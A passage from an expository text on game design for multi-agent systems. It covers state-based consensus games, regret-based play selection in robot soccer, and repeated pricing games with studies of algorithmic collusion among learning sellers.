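An agent that lowers its number by 5 adds 5 to its balance, and transfers between agents cancel out, so the numbers and balances together always add up to the starting total. The agents may break the constraint for a while, but the balances show by how much.

Each agent's cost penalises disagreement and non-zero balances:

Jᵢ = 2 Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² + bᵢ² + Σ bⱼ².

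The sums run over agent i's neighbours, and all quantities are those that result from the current actions. The cost has to include the neighbours' balances because an agent whose cost depended only on its own balance would pass all of it on.

The only possible equilibrium of this game has every agent's number at the starting mean. If two neighbours have different balances, either can lower its cost with a transfer that evens them out, so at equilibrium all the balances are equal. An agent gains nothing by changing its number only if bᵢ = 2 Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ). Summing these conditions over all agents cancels the differences in pairs, so the balances sum to zero and, since they are equal, each is zero. Every agent's number is then the average of its neighbours' numbers, so in a connected network all the numbers are the same. Because no balances are outstanding, the numbers add up to their starting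 total.

In the line of five, having all agents at 5 is no longer an equilibrium. The numbers would add up to 25 instead of 20, so the balances would add up to −5, and at least one agent could lower its cost.

Li and Marden had to adapt the definition of equilibrium because the state can move. In a recurrent state equilibrium, repeating the same actions eventually returns the state to its starting point, and at no state along the way can an agent lower its present cost by changing its own action. At such an equilibrium of the consensus game, the state stays still, although transfers may circulate as long as each agent passes on as much as it receives. *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* (Li and Marden, 2013) uses a simpler definition, the stationary state Nash equilibrium, which requires the state to stay still.

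They also extended the idea of a potential game. In a state-based potential game, a function Φ(x, a) acts as an ordinary potential for the agents' costs in any given state. It must also satisfy

Φ(x, a) = Φ(f(x, a), 0),

where 0 is the null action, which leaves the state unchanged. This second condition carries progress over from one step to the next. If the agents lower the potential in one step and then do nothing, it stays at the lower value.

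These papers use gradient play, a learning rule in which each agent adjusts its number and transfers a little in the direction that lowers its cost fastest. For the consensus game, Li and Marden proved that the agents approach the mean exponentially fast if the steps are small enough. They add that the agents don't have to update at the same time. If the second thermometer misses the first step, the first still has a number of 15 and a balance of 5, and the agents can then reach 5 instead of 3.75.

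The records still have to be accurate. If an agent deducts a transfer that its neighbour never receives, the total is wrong from then on, and the agents will settle on the wrong number, as they do when the standard algorithm misses a step.

### Penalties and barriers

The 2011 paper extends the method to any task in which agents minimise a smooth convex cost φ(v) under linear constraints. For a single constraint Σ Aᵢvᵢ ≤ C, each agent keeps an estimate eᵢ of how far the whole team is over the limit. The update is

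eᵢ ← eᵢ + Aᵢv̂ᵢ + (estimate received) − (estimate passed on).

If the estimates start with the right total, they always add up to the true violation, Σ Aᵢvᵢ − C, even when individual estimates are badly wrong. The balance in the consensus game is an estimate of this kind with the sign reversed.

Engineers often handle such constraints with prices. The agents settle while the prices are fixed, then the prices change and the agents settle again. Li and Marden object that it is hard to know when the agents have settled and the prices should change. In their design, the estimates change at the same time as the decisions.

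One version of the design uses a penalty. Agent i pays its marginal contribution to φ, which it must be able to work out locally, plus μ Σ [max(0, eⱼ)]² summed over itself and its neighbours. Only positive estimates cost anything. With n agents, the equilibria are exactly the solutions of

minimise φ(v) + (μ/n) [max(0, Σ Aᵢvᵢ − C)]².

The agents usually exceed the limit slightly, because the penalty for a small violation is small. The violation shrinks as the designer raises μ. Average consensus is a special case in which the equilibrium is exactly right for any positive μ.

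The other version uses a barrier, replacing the penalty with −μ Σ log(−eⱼ). This term grows without limit as an estimate approaches zero from below, and the rules forbid any action that would take the estimate past zero. If the agents start inside the constraint, they stay inside it, and the result approaches the optimum as μ shrinks. Li notes that this method cannot handle equality constraints, because they have no interior. It therefore cannot solve average consensus.

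Li and Marden simulated consensus among 61 agents on a plane. The agents converged on the weighted average of their starting positions. Disagreement accounted for most of the potential at first. Later, when the agents were close together, most of it came from the estimates, so the agents spent much of the run correcting the total.

Their other simulation had four channels sharing an optical fibre. Each channel's signal must exceed the noise by a given factor, but raising one channel's power adds noise to the others. The aim is to minimise total power, and each channel communicates only with the next one in a line.

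| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimum** | 14.19 | 19.61 | 12.87 | 6.63 | 53.30 |
| **Penalty (μ = 50)** | 14.20 | 19.62 | 12.88 | 6.63 | 53.34 |
| **Barrier (μ = 0.05)** | 14.30 | 19.77 | 12.98 | 6.68 | 53.73 |

Both results are within about 1 per cent of the optimum, and the barrier version met every channel's requirement throughout. But the penalty result is closer to the optimum than the theory predicts. Solving the penalised problem with μ = 50 gives a total power of only about 44, because the channels can save a lot of power by falling about 1 per cent short of their requirements. The run may have used a larger μ or stopped before the channels settled.

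A later example in Li's thesis fits the theory well. Four generators have to meet a demand of 12 as cheaply as possible, and the best outputs are 2, 2, 4 and 4. The penalty version settled at 1.97, 1.97, 3.93 and 3.93, slightly short of the demand. The barrier version settled at 2.03, 2.03, 4.02 and 4.02. It took longer but met the demand at every step.

These are small, noise-free simulations of designs that already have proofs, so they mainly illustrate the proofs. They provide little evidence of how the method would perform with lost messages or faulty agents.

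### Utilities that divide the total

A state also removes a limit on coverage games and other tasks where agents share out value. Utilities are budget-balanced if they always add up to the system's welfare:

Σ Uᵢ(a) = W(a).

Equal shares are budget-balanced, but marginal contributions are not, because two sensors on the same area both receive nothing. In *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, Marden and Wierman (2009) proved that budget-balanced utilities cannot guarantee that the best arrangement is an equilibrium.

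The earlier example of two sensors and a shared area worth 2.1 shows why. Equal shares failed there because a sensor on a private area worth 1 gained by joining the other sensor in the shared area. Any other fixed division can fail in the same way, because one sensor must receive at least half of the shared area's value, and if only that sensor has a private area, it still gains by leaving it.

Marden and Wierman showed that the limit disappears if utilities can also depend on a state. In the two-sensor example, a record of which sensor reached the shared area first would be enough. That sensor gets the full 2.1 and any later arrival gets nothing, so the utilities still add up to the welfare. If the sensor without a private area is already on the shared one, the other has no reason to join it. But the record does not rule out poor equilibria. If the sensor with the private area reaches the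 shared area first, it will stay there, and coverage will be only 2.1.

Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, found a second problem that a state also removes. If utilities are local, scalable and budget-balanced, guaranteeing an equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random requires computing Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could have arrived. For interchangeable sensors, this is an equal share, but if the agents differ, the calculation can involve every subset of them, which is about a million subsets for 20 agents.

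These limits matter less to an engineer who programs every agent, because the utilities are then just numbers in software and do not have to add up to a particular total. Requiring budget balance can even hurt performance. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that a standard method of proving performance guarantees favours budget-balanced utilities, although utilities that add up to less than the total value can do better in coverage problems. Gairing's utilities for larger teams are an example, since two sensors on the same area together receive less than its full value.

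Budget balance matters more when the utilities are real payments to people or firms. These agents may also have private costs of taking part, and *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that Shapley payments may then leave no pure-strategy equilibrium.

### Myopic agents with a memory

The balances in the consensus game are a state that exists only because the designer added it, whereas the warehouse robots' batteries drain whether or not the designer models their charge. The balances serve as a memory of the starting numbers, spread across the network.

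The agents also remain myopic. They consider how their actions will affect the state in the current step but, unlike racing cars, do not plan further ahead. In the consensus game, they lose nothing by this once they reach the mean, because every agent's cost is then zero, the lowest possible, and even an agent that planned ahead would have no reason to leave. In the optical fibre, each channel's cost includes its own power, so a channel that planned ahead might do better by using less power and leaving the others to adjust. The design prevents this only because the engineer programs all the channels.

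A state-based design keeps much of the separation between utilities and learning rules, but not quite as much as Li and Marden suggest. Their 2011 paper says that virtually any learning algorithm will reach an equilibrium in a state-based potential game. The 2013 paper gives that result for games with finitely many states and actions. When agents choose from a continuous range, as they do in consensus, that paper proves convergence only for gradient play.

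The consensus game's multiple stages are also partly a modelling choice. A modeller could let each agent choose its final number and its total transfer to each neighbour, all at once. The balances would follow from these choices, and the resulting single-stage game would still have the mean as its only equilibrium. But an agent's cost would then depend on transfers made by its neighbours' neighbours, which Li and Marden's definition of a local cost does not allow.

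## Robot soccer: payoffs learned during the match

A robot soccer team has to learn the values of its plans by trying them during the match. Its engineers design its utility around scoring and not conceding, but they have no formula for how often a plan will produce a goal against unfamiliar opponents. By contrast, a sensor in a coverage game or an agent in average consensus can calculate its utility from a formula and what it observes nearby.

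CMDragons, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, learned payoffs during its matches at RoboCup 2003, a robot soccer competition in Padua. *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans Enabling Opponent-Adaptive Play Selection* (Bowling, Browning and Veloso, 2004) describes the system. In the team's league, each side has five small robots that play with an orange golf ball on a field 2.8 metres long. Cameras above the field track the robots and the ball, and one computer can direct a whole team, so the agents in this game are the two teams, not the individual robots.

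### Plays and the playbook

A play is a plan for the whole team. In "Two Attackers, Pass from Corner", one robot passes the ball out of the opponents' corner while another moves into position, receives the pass and shoots. Two more robots defend. Each play defines when it applies (here, when the team is attacking and the ball is in one of the opponents' corners), when it ends, and a list of tasks for the four robots other than the goalkeeper.

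A playbook typically has about 15 plays, and the engineers often changed it between matches. When a play ends, the computer chooses the next one at random from those that apply, with probabilities that depend on earlier results. Each play has a weight, which the computer multiplies by a factor that depends on the play's outcome.

| Outcome | Typical cause | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The team scores or wins a penalty | 3/2 |
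| Completed | The robots finish the planned sequence | 11/10 |
| Aborted | The team loses the attack or runs out of time | 10/11 |
| Failed | The team concedes a penalty | 2/3 |

A success and a failure cancel out, and four completions count for slightly less than one success. Bowling and colleagues chose these values for symmetry and to produce changes large enough to matter within a short match, rather than deriving them from a theory.

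The system learns only from its own results. It doesn't model the opponents, because its designers thought an accurate model of an unfamiliar team would rarely be practical. In earlier simulations, the designers tested four attacking plays against three simple defences and found that the best play depended on the defence, so they could not choose the best play in advance.

### Regret and the selection rule

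Learning which play works best is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes a gambler who chooses among several machines and sees only the payout of the one chosen. The analysis makes no statistical assumptions about the payouts, which suits a match in which opponents may change tactics.

The usual measure of success is regret. Let rᵢ(t) be the reward that play i would earn at selection t, and let r(t) be the reward the team actually earns. After T selections,

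Regret(T) = maxᵢ Σ rᵢ(t) − Σ r(t).

If the best single play would have produced 12 goals and the team scored 9, its regret is 3 goals. A learning rule is called "no-regret" if Regret(T)/T approaches zero as T grows.

If the team could see what every play would have earned, it could use a rule called Hedge, which chooses each play with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward so far. Log-linear learning is similar but uses current utilities instead of accumulated rewards. In a match, however, the team sees only the result of the play it chose, so a play could build up a larger total simply because the team chose it more often.

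Exp3, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, corrects for this by dividing each observed reward by the probability of having chosen that play. Suppose the team chooses play i with probability P(i). Its estimate of the play's reward is rᵢ/P(i) if it chooses the play and zero otherwise, so on average the estimate equals rᵢ. In terms of weights, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ × mᵢ^(1/P(i)),

where mᵢ is the multiplier for the outcome.

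Some plays apply only in certain situations, which complicates the learning further. Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, with prediction algorithms that abstain on some rounds, now known as sleeping experts. When a play does not apply, CMDragons' version leaves its weight unchanged and rescales the weights of the other plays so that their sum also stays the same. A specialised play then neither gains nor loses weight from situations in which the team could not have used it.

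The definition of regret also has to change, because the team cannot use one play throughout if that play sometimes doesn't apply. Regret now compares the team's performance with that of the best fixed mixture of plays. At each selection, the mixture includes only the plays that apply, with their probabilities scaled up to total 1.

The paper gives an example with three plays, each with a weight of 1. Corner does not apply, but Offense 1 and Offense 2 do, so each of those two has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. The team chooses Offense 2 and scores. The multiplier is 1.5 and the exponent is 1/0.5 = 2, so the weight of Offense 2 rises to 1.5² = 2.25. The weights of the two offense plays now total 3.25, and multiplying both by 2/3.25 restores their original total of 2.

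| Play | Weight before | After the goal | After rescaling | Probability if all three apply next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offense 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Offense 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Corner's probability is still one third. Without rescaling, it would have dropped to 0.235 even though the team had learned nothing about Corner. Bowling and colleagues give this figure in a correction to their original table.

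### The match against Toin Albatross

CMDragons beat Toin Albatross 10–0 at RoboCup 2003, the widest margin possible, because matches end when one team leads by ten goals. Four of the 16 plays in the playbook were for attacking. Two of those four allowed deflections, in which one robot kicks the ball at a teammate that redirects it towards the goal.

| Play | Formation | Deflections | What happened in the first half |
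|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One attacker, one player near halfway, two deep defenders | No | Rarely chosen until it produced a goal late in the half |
| 2 | Same as play 1 | Yes | Never succeeded |
| 3 | One attacker, three deep defenders | No | Never succeeded |
| 4 | Two attackers, two deep defenders | Yes | Produced three goals early and soon dominated |

After its late goal, play 1 overtook play 4 and stayed dominant for the rest of the match. Bowling and colleagues consider play 1 the best choice because deflected shots can miss and go out of play, but they say they don't know why it suddenly worked. The opponents may have changed their approach around the time of a timeout, or play 1 may have been unlucky before.

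Much of the jump's size comes from the selection rule. Suppose a play has a probability of 10 per cent. One goal multiplies its weight by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raises its probability to 87 per cent. One failure would cut its probability to 0.2 per cent, and the team would then try it about once in 500 selections. A play with a probability of 90 per cent drops only to 85 per cent after a failure. Dividing by the probability makes the estimates right on average, but very noisy over a few dozen selections.

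The match shows that the rule can change a team's behaviour quickly, but it doesn't show whether the changes help. Testing that would require comparing the rule with random play selection, or with always using one play, while keeping the robots, playbook and opponents the same. The paper reports no such comparison for the Exp3-based rule, and a team good enough to win 10–0 might well have won without adapting. CMDragons also won the American Open in 2003 and reached the semi-finals in Padua, but those results depended on the robots' speed, vision and ball control as well as on play selection.

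The earlier simulations came closest to a controlled test. In them, a simpler rule for updating the weights improved performance within a single match, but it sometimes got stuck on poor choices, so the designers adopted Exp3. The simulated defences were also much simpler than a real opponent.

Another weakness of the scoring of plays is that it doesn't account for the match score or the time left. McMillen (2009) observes in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems* that winning a timed match matters more than the margin. A team that is a goal behind near the end should accept risks that would be foolish if it were a goal ahead. The value of a play therefore depends on the score and the remaining time, and McMillen computes policies that treat both as part of the game's state. CMDragons' conditions for when a play applies can account for some of the state, such as the ball's position, but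 a goal earns the same multiplier whatever the score.

### What low regret guarantees in one match

According to course notes from the University of Washington, Exp3's expected regret is at most √(2nT ln n) for n options and T selections, when the loss from each selection is between 0 and 1. With four plays and 60 selections, the limit is about 26. Even if one play would have succeeded every time, the team is therefore guaranteed only about 34 successes on average. With 16 plays, the limit is 73, which guarantees nothing because there are only 60 selections. To guarantee expected regret of at most 5 per cent of the maximum with four plays, the team would need about 4,400 selections, or more than 70 matches of this length against the same opponents.

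Even the limit of 26 requires much smaller changes to the weights than CMDragons made. The rule's step size controls how strongly each result changes the weights, and a step size of about 0.11 gives the limit of 26. On the same scale, the difference between CMDragons' multipliers for success and failure corresponds to 0.81. Steps that large may work well in practice, but the standard proof then provides no useful guarantee for one match. The designers had to choose between adapting within a match and keeping a guarantee that holds only over many matches.

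### Average play and current play

If both sides in a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret rules, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium over time.

The proof adds the two sides' regrets. One side's regret is what it could have earned with the best fixed reply to the other's average play, minus what it did earn. When the regrets are added together, the actual earnings cancel because they are equal and opposite. Dividing the result by T gives the sum of the gains each side could make by abandoning its average strategy. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, this sum shrinks to zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo et al., 2025) extends this result to networks of agents whose payoffs always add up to zero.

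The teams' current strategies may not approach an equilibrium. Suppose an attack can go left or right and the defence can cover only one side. At equilibrium, both teams choose a side at random with equal probabilities. But learning teams may go through long phases in which most attacks go left until the defence shifts, and then most go right. Overall, each team may choose each side about half the time, but an opponent who recognised the current phase could stop nearly every attack. Cai and colleagues note that many common learning rules cycle or even behave chaotically in simple zero-sum games.

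Robots act on their current strategies, so researchers have looked for rules under which those strategies themselves converge, known as last-iterate convergence. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is much harder to achieve if each side sees only its own payoffs. This is because an equilibrium strategy can hide the information that the other side needs. If the defence covers both sides equally well, attacks to the left and right succeed equally often, and the attackers learn nothing about how the two options differ. A defence close to equilibrium leaves only a small difference, which takes a long time to detect.

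The table shows how fast the gap to equilibrium shrinks. The gap is the total that the two sides could gain by changing strategy. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only for comparing rates.

| Strategies that converge | Information after each round | Gap after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Own payoff | T^(−1/2) | 400 |
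| Current (Fiegel and colleagues) | Own payoff | T^(−1/4) | 160,000 |
| Current (Cai and colleagues) | Own payoff | T^(−1/5) | 3.2 million |
| Current (Cai and colleagues) | Payoff of every possible action | 1/T | 20 |

In 2023, the best guarantee of this kind was T^(−1/8). Cai and colleagues improved on it by having each side play the average of the strategies that an existing rule would have produced, since this average converges. Fiegel and colleagues then reached T^(−1/4) and proved that, under their way of measuring the average gap, no rule can do better. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) achieves the same rate when the players choose from convex sets, which can include continuous ranges, instead of a short list of actions.

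Soccer robots might escape this limit, because it applies only if a side cannot see the other's actions. Fiegel and colleagues point out that a player who sees them can estimate every entry in the payoff table, which brings the rate back to T^(−1/2). CMDragons had cameras above the field, so when its designers chose to ignore the opponents' behaviour, they discarded information that could have sped up learning. To use it, the team would have had to recognise which defence the opponents were playing.

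All of these convergence results also require both sides to follow suitable rules. In one of Fiegel and colleagues' methods, the two players even use a shared random number to explore at the same moments. An engineer can arrange this when training two programs against each other in simulation, but not when playing an opposing team.

Low regret guarantees less outside zero-sum games. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that average play in these games reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action while the others' play stayed the same.

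Under fictitious play, the two warehouse robots always chose the same aisle as each other and averaged 1.8 deliveries each an hour. Each could have averaged 2.6 by staying in either aisle, so each had a regret of 0.8 per hour. A no-regret rule would bring each robot's long-run average to at least 2.6, because whatever the other robot does, one of the two aisles would have earned at least that much. Taking turns in the wide aisle would give them 4 each, but low regret does not guarantee that they will find this arrangement.

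### Opponents that react

Bowling and colleagues write that a team with no regret will eventually do at least as well as its most effective play. This is true only if the opponents would have behaved the same way whatever plays the team chose. Suppose deflections work until the defenders drop back to block them. Ordinary regret measures every other play against the defence that actually occurred, including the response to the deflections, even though a team that never used a deflection might have faced a different defence all match.

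Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a rule can even achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. If a play provokes a defence against which nothing works, a team that keeps using it has almost no regret, because no other play would have succeeded against that defence either. They propose a different measure, policy regret. Let rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the reward at selection t after the sequence of plays x₁ to xₜ. Then

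Policy regret(T) = maxᵢ Σ rₜ(i, …, i) − Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

The first sum is what the team would have earned by using play i from the start, with the opponents reacting to that choice.

In some games, a player cannot have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. In an example by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, a player that used the same action in the last two rounds earns 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If the last two actions differ, the player earns nothing, whatever it does. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 per round, and no fixed action could do better, so policy regret is low. Ordinary regret is high, because in each round a switch would have earned 1. A player that alternates between two actions earns nothing and has no ordinary regret, since no action would have earned anything, but its policy regret is 1/2 per round.

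No rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that looks only at the player's first action and punishes one choice for the rest of the game. If a team starts by choosing among four plays with equal probability, it has a one in four chance of picking the punished one, and nothing it does later can end the punishment. Its ordinary regret stays at zero, because every play does equally badly after the mistake.

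The problem becomes solvable if the opponents react only to the last m actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds, long enough for the opponents to settle into their response, and treat the batch's average result as a single observation. With Exp3, total policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for ordinary regret. With four plays and opponents who react only to the previous play, the paper's bounds guarantee an average policy regret of 0.1 after about 260,000 selections, compared with about 3,900 for the same average ordinary regret.

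The two measures agree better if the opponent is a cautious learner too. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that if both players use no-regret rules whose choices depend little on the last few rounds, both also have low policy regret. Exp3 with small steps meets this condition. CMDragons' version is much less stable, since a single goal can raise a play's selection probability from 10 to 87 per cent. Human engineers who change a playbook during a timeout do not follow such a rule.

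Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that comparing a player only with fixed actions is too weak a test. Their measure, repeated policy regret, compares the player with strategies that react to the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player always gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's repeated version, players with low ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last action earn 0.6 each. They have high ordinary regret but low repeated policy regret, because the latter counts the retaliation that a defection would provoke.

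Liu and colleagues also prove that this regret can be kept low only if the comparison strategies change slowly and neither those strategies nor the opponents have perfect memory. Limiting memory to the previous round is not enough, because a player can use its own actions to record earlier events, much as the balances in the consensus game stored information about the past. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially.

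One of the algorithms converts the repeated game into a Markov game whose state is the last M rounds of play. If two soccer teams had four plays each, there would be 16 combinations per round and 4,096 states for a memory of three rounds, far more than the number of play selections in a match. The algorithm also requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly.

Soccer also has a physical state, which changes with every kick. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games with changing states. If the opponent always responds with the policy that is worst for the learner, minimising policy regret in a zero-sum Markov game amounts to learning an equilibrium policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) covers games in which the learner cannot see the full state. In its model, the opponent's policy depends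 on the learner's last m policies, so it stops changing once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes. But if an episode in soccer is a whole match, a team may play only one episode against a given opponent in a tournament.

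## Pricing algorithms: the same game repeated

Two sellers on an online marketplace can face each other thousands of times, whereas a soccer team may meet a given opponent only once. Each seller can see what the other charged earlier and respond. This allows outcomes that a single round rules out, even if the payoffs are the same in every round.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. The table shows the profits from one round, with seller A's first.

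| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| **A prices low** | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both firms to price low. If B prices high, A earns 16 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 6 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. B faces the same choice, so both earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both priced high. The utilities are inherited, since each firm wants its own profit and no engineer can rewrite both firms' aims. Customers benefit from the low prices, because the sellers' extra profit at high prices would come from customers.

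### How retaliation supports a high price

Suppose the sellers play this game indefinitely, with a discount factor of δ. Pricing low in every round is still an equilibrium, but there are others. For example, both sellers could price high until one of them prices low, after which both price low forever. James Friedman analysed this kind of strategy, known as a grim trigger, in 1971.

A seller that keeps pricing high earns 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 16 once and 6 in every later round. Undercutting does not pay if

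10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10δ, so high prices are an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.6. The threat is credible because once both sellers price low, neither gains by raising its price alone.

Permanent retaliation is risky, since a single mistake ends the high prices for good. If the sellers instead price low for k rounds and then return to the high price, an undercutter gains 6 at first and loses 4 in each of the next k rounds. Undercutting does not pay if

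4(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 6.

One round of low prices is never enough. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.82, and three if it is at least 0.69.

All these arrangements work only if sellers remember past prices and take future profits into account. Each seller also has high ordinary regret (6 per round here), as cooperating players did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a known last round matters

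Cooperation breaks down if both sellers know which round is the last. In that round they have no future profits to protect, so both price low whatever has happened before. They can foresee this in the second-last round, so no threat or promise about the last round is believable, and both price low again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, and in theory the number of rounds makes no difference.

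An uncertain ending avoids the problem. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, the sellers can treat that chance as a discount factor of 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.6. The unravelling also depends on the single-stage game having only one equilibrium. The warehouse robots' aisle game has three, so even with a known last hour, the robots could agree to base the choice of who gets the wide aisle in that hour on how each behaved earlier.

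### The folk theorem

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, describes how many outcomes repetition can support. It uses each agent's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on an agent that responds as well as it can:

vᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [max over aᵢ of Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

In the pricing game this is 6, because a seller can always price low and earn at least that much.

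According to the folk theorem, if some pattern of play gives every agent an average payoff above its minmax payoff, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces the same averages when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The standard version also assumes that the agents play the same game every round, there is no known last round and everyone can see past actions.

A Nash equilibrium may rest on threats that an agent would not want to carry out. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger version of the folk theorem in which every threat is credible. With three or more agents, their proof also requires that the possible payoffs vary enough for the group to punish or reward one agent without doing the same to all the others.

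The folk theorem allows some odd outcomes. For example, both sellers could price high in two rounds out of three, and A could undercut B in the third without retaliation. A would average 12 and B about 7.3, which B would accept if the alternative were 6 forever. The single-stage analysis predicted one outcome for this game, whereas the folk theorem permits a range of outcomes and does not determine which one will occur or how sellers that cannot talk to each other would settle on it.

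### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find such an arrangement on their own. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude or gave them a model of the market. Demand for seller i's product was

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)],

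where pᵢ is the price, aᵢ is the product's quality, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing from these sellers, and μ measures how different the products are. The sum runs over all sellers. In the main experiment, two identical sellers had a quality of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit, with a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.95. The single-round equilibrium price is then about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The threshold for a grim trigger at the monopoly price is about 0.4, so these sellers were easily patient enough for collusion.

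Each seller used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) for the long-run value of each action a in each situation s. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices per seller, there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After charging price a, earning profit π and reaching situation s′, the program updated a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

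The maximum is over the prices a′ available next, and α controls how fast the program learns. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes explored by picking one at random. It explored less over time, and in the representative experiment random picks made up about 2 per cent of choices after a million rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain,

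Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ is the profit at the single-round equilibrium and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the settings for learning and exploration, and averaged 85 per cent in the representative experiment of 1,000 runs. With three sellers it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

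To test whether retaliation sustained the high prices, the experimenters forced one seller to undercut for a single round after learning had finished. In runs where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent in response. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut typically reduced the undercutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The programs never used a grim trigger, which a random low price would soon have set off while they were still exploring.

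Removing memory or patience eliminated most of the extra profit. Without memory the profit gain was modest, and at a discount factor of 0.35 it was 16 per cent. Up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the coarse list of prices, which did not include the exact equilibrium price.

### Retaliation or failure to learn

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, showed that the way a program updates its estimates can produce high prices without retaliation. Their programs gave no weight to future profits, so threats of retaliation could not have influenced them. Prices could still come close to the monopoly level under asynchronous updating, in which a program learns only about the price it charged. Prices were competitive under synchronous updating, in which a program also calculates what every other price would have earned.

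The two-seller game shows how this can happen. Suppose a short-sighted program estimates that the high price will earn 10 and the low price 6, because both sellers were pricing low when it last tried the low price. It keeps choosing the high price, so it never updates its estimate for the low price, even though undercutting would now earn 16. If it calculated the profit from both prices after every round, it would switch immediately. Firms often know enough about demand to do this calculation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous programs changed their prices significantly.

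Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the difference lies in how the programs explore. A program can explore mechanically by starting with estimates that are far too high, trying one price until the estimate for that price falls, and then moving on to another. A program that explores randomly keeps returning to prices it had rejected, so it can discover that undercutting is profitable. They maintain that asynchronous programs that explore randomly learn genuine collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and examine how this depends on the amount and type of exploration.

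The most detailed challenge to the retaliation account is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). It repeats the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, then stops the learning and examines the finished strategies. The forced undercut again led to lower prices followed by a recovery, and it was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But in that test the undercutter goes back to its learned strategy after one round, which may be a poor response to what its rival does next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the best long-run plan against each rival's fixed strategy. On average, this plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy.

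This seems to contradict the original study, where both sellers played best responses in about half the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the original test covered only one-step changes from the usual path of prices. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because finding the best choice at every later step is not a linear problem. Training may also explain part of the difference, since all 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five other pairs by the original procedure, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are a small sample.

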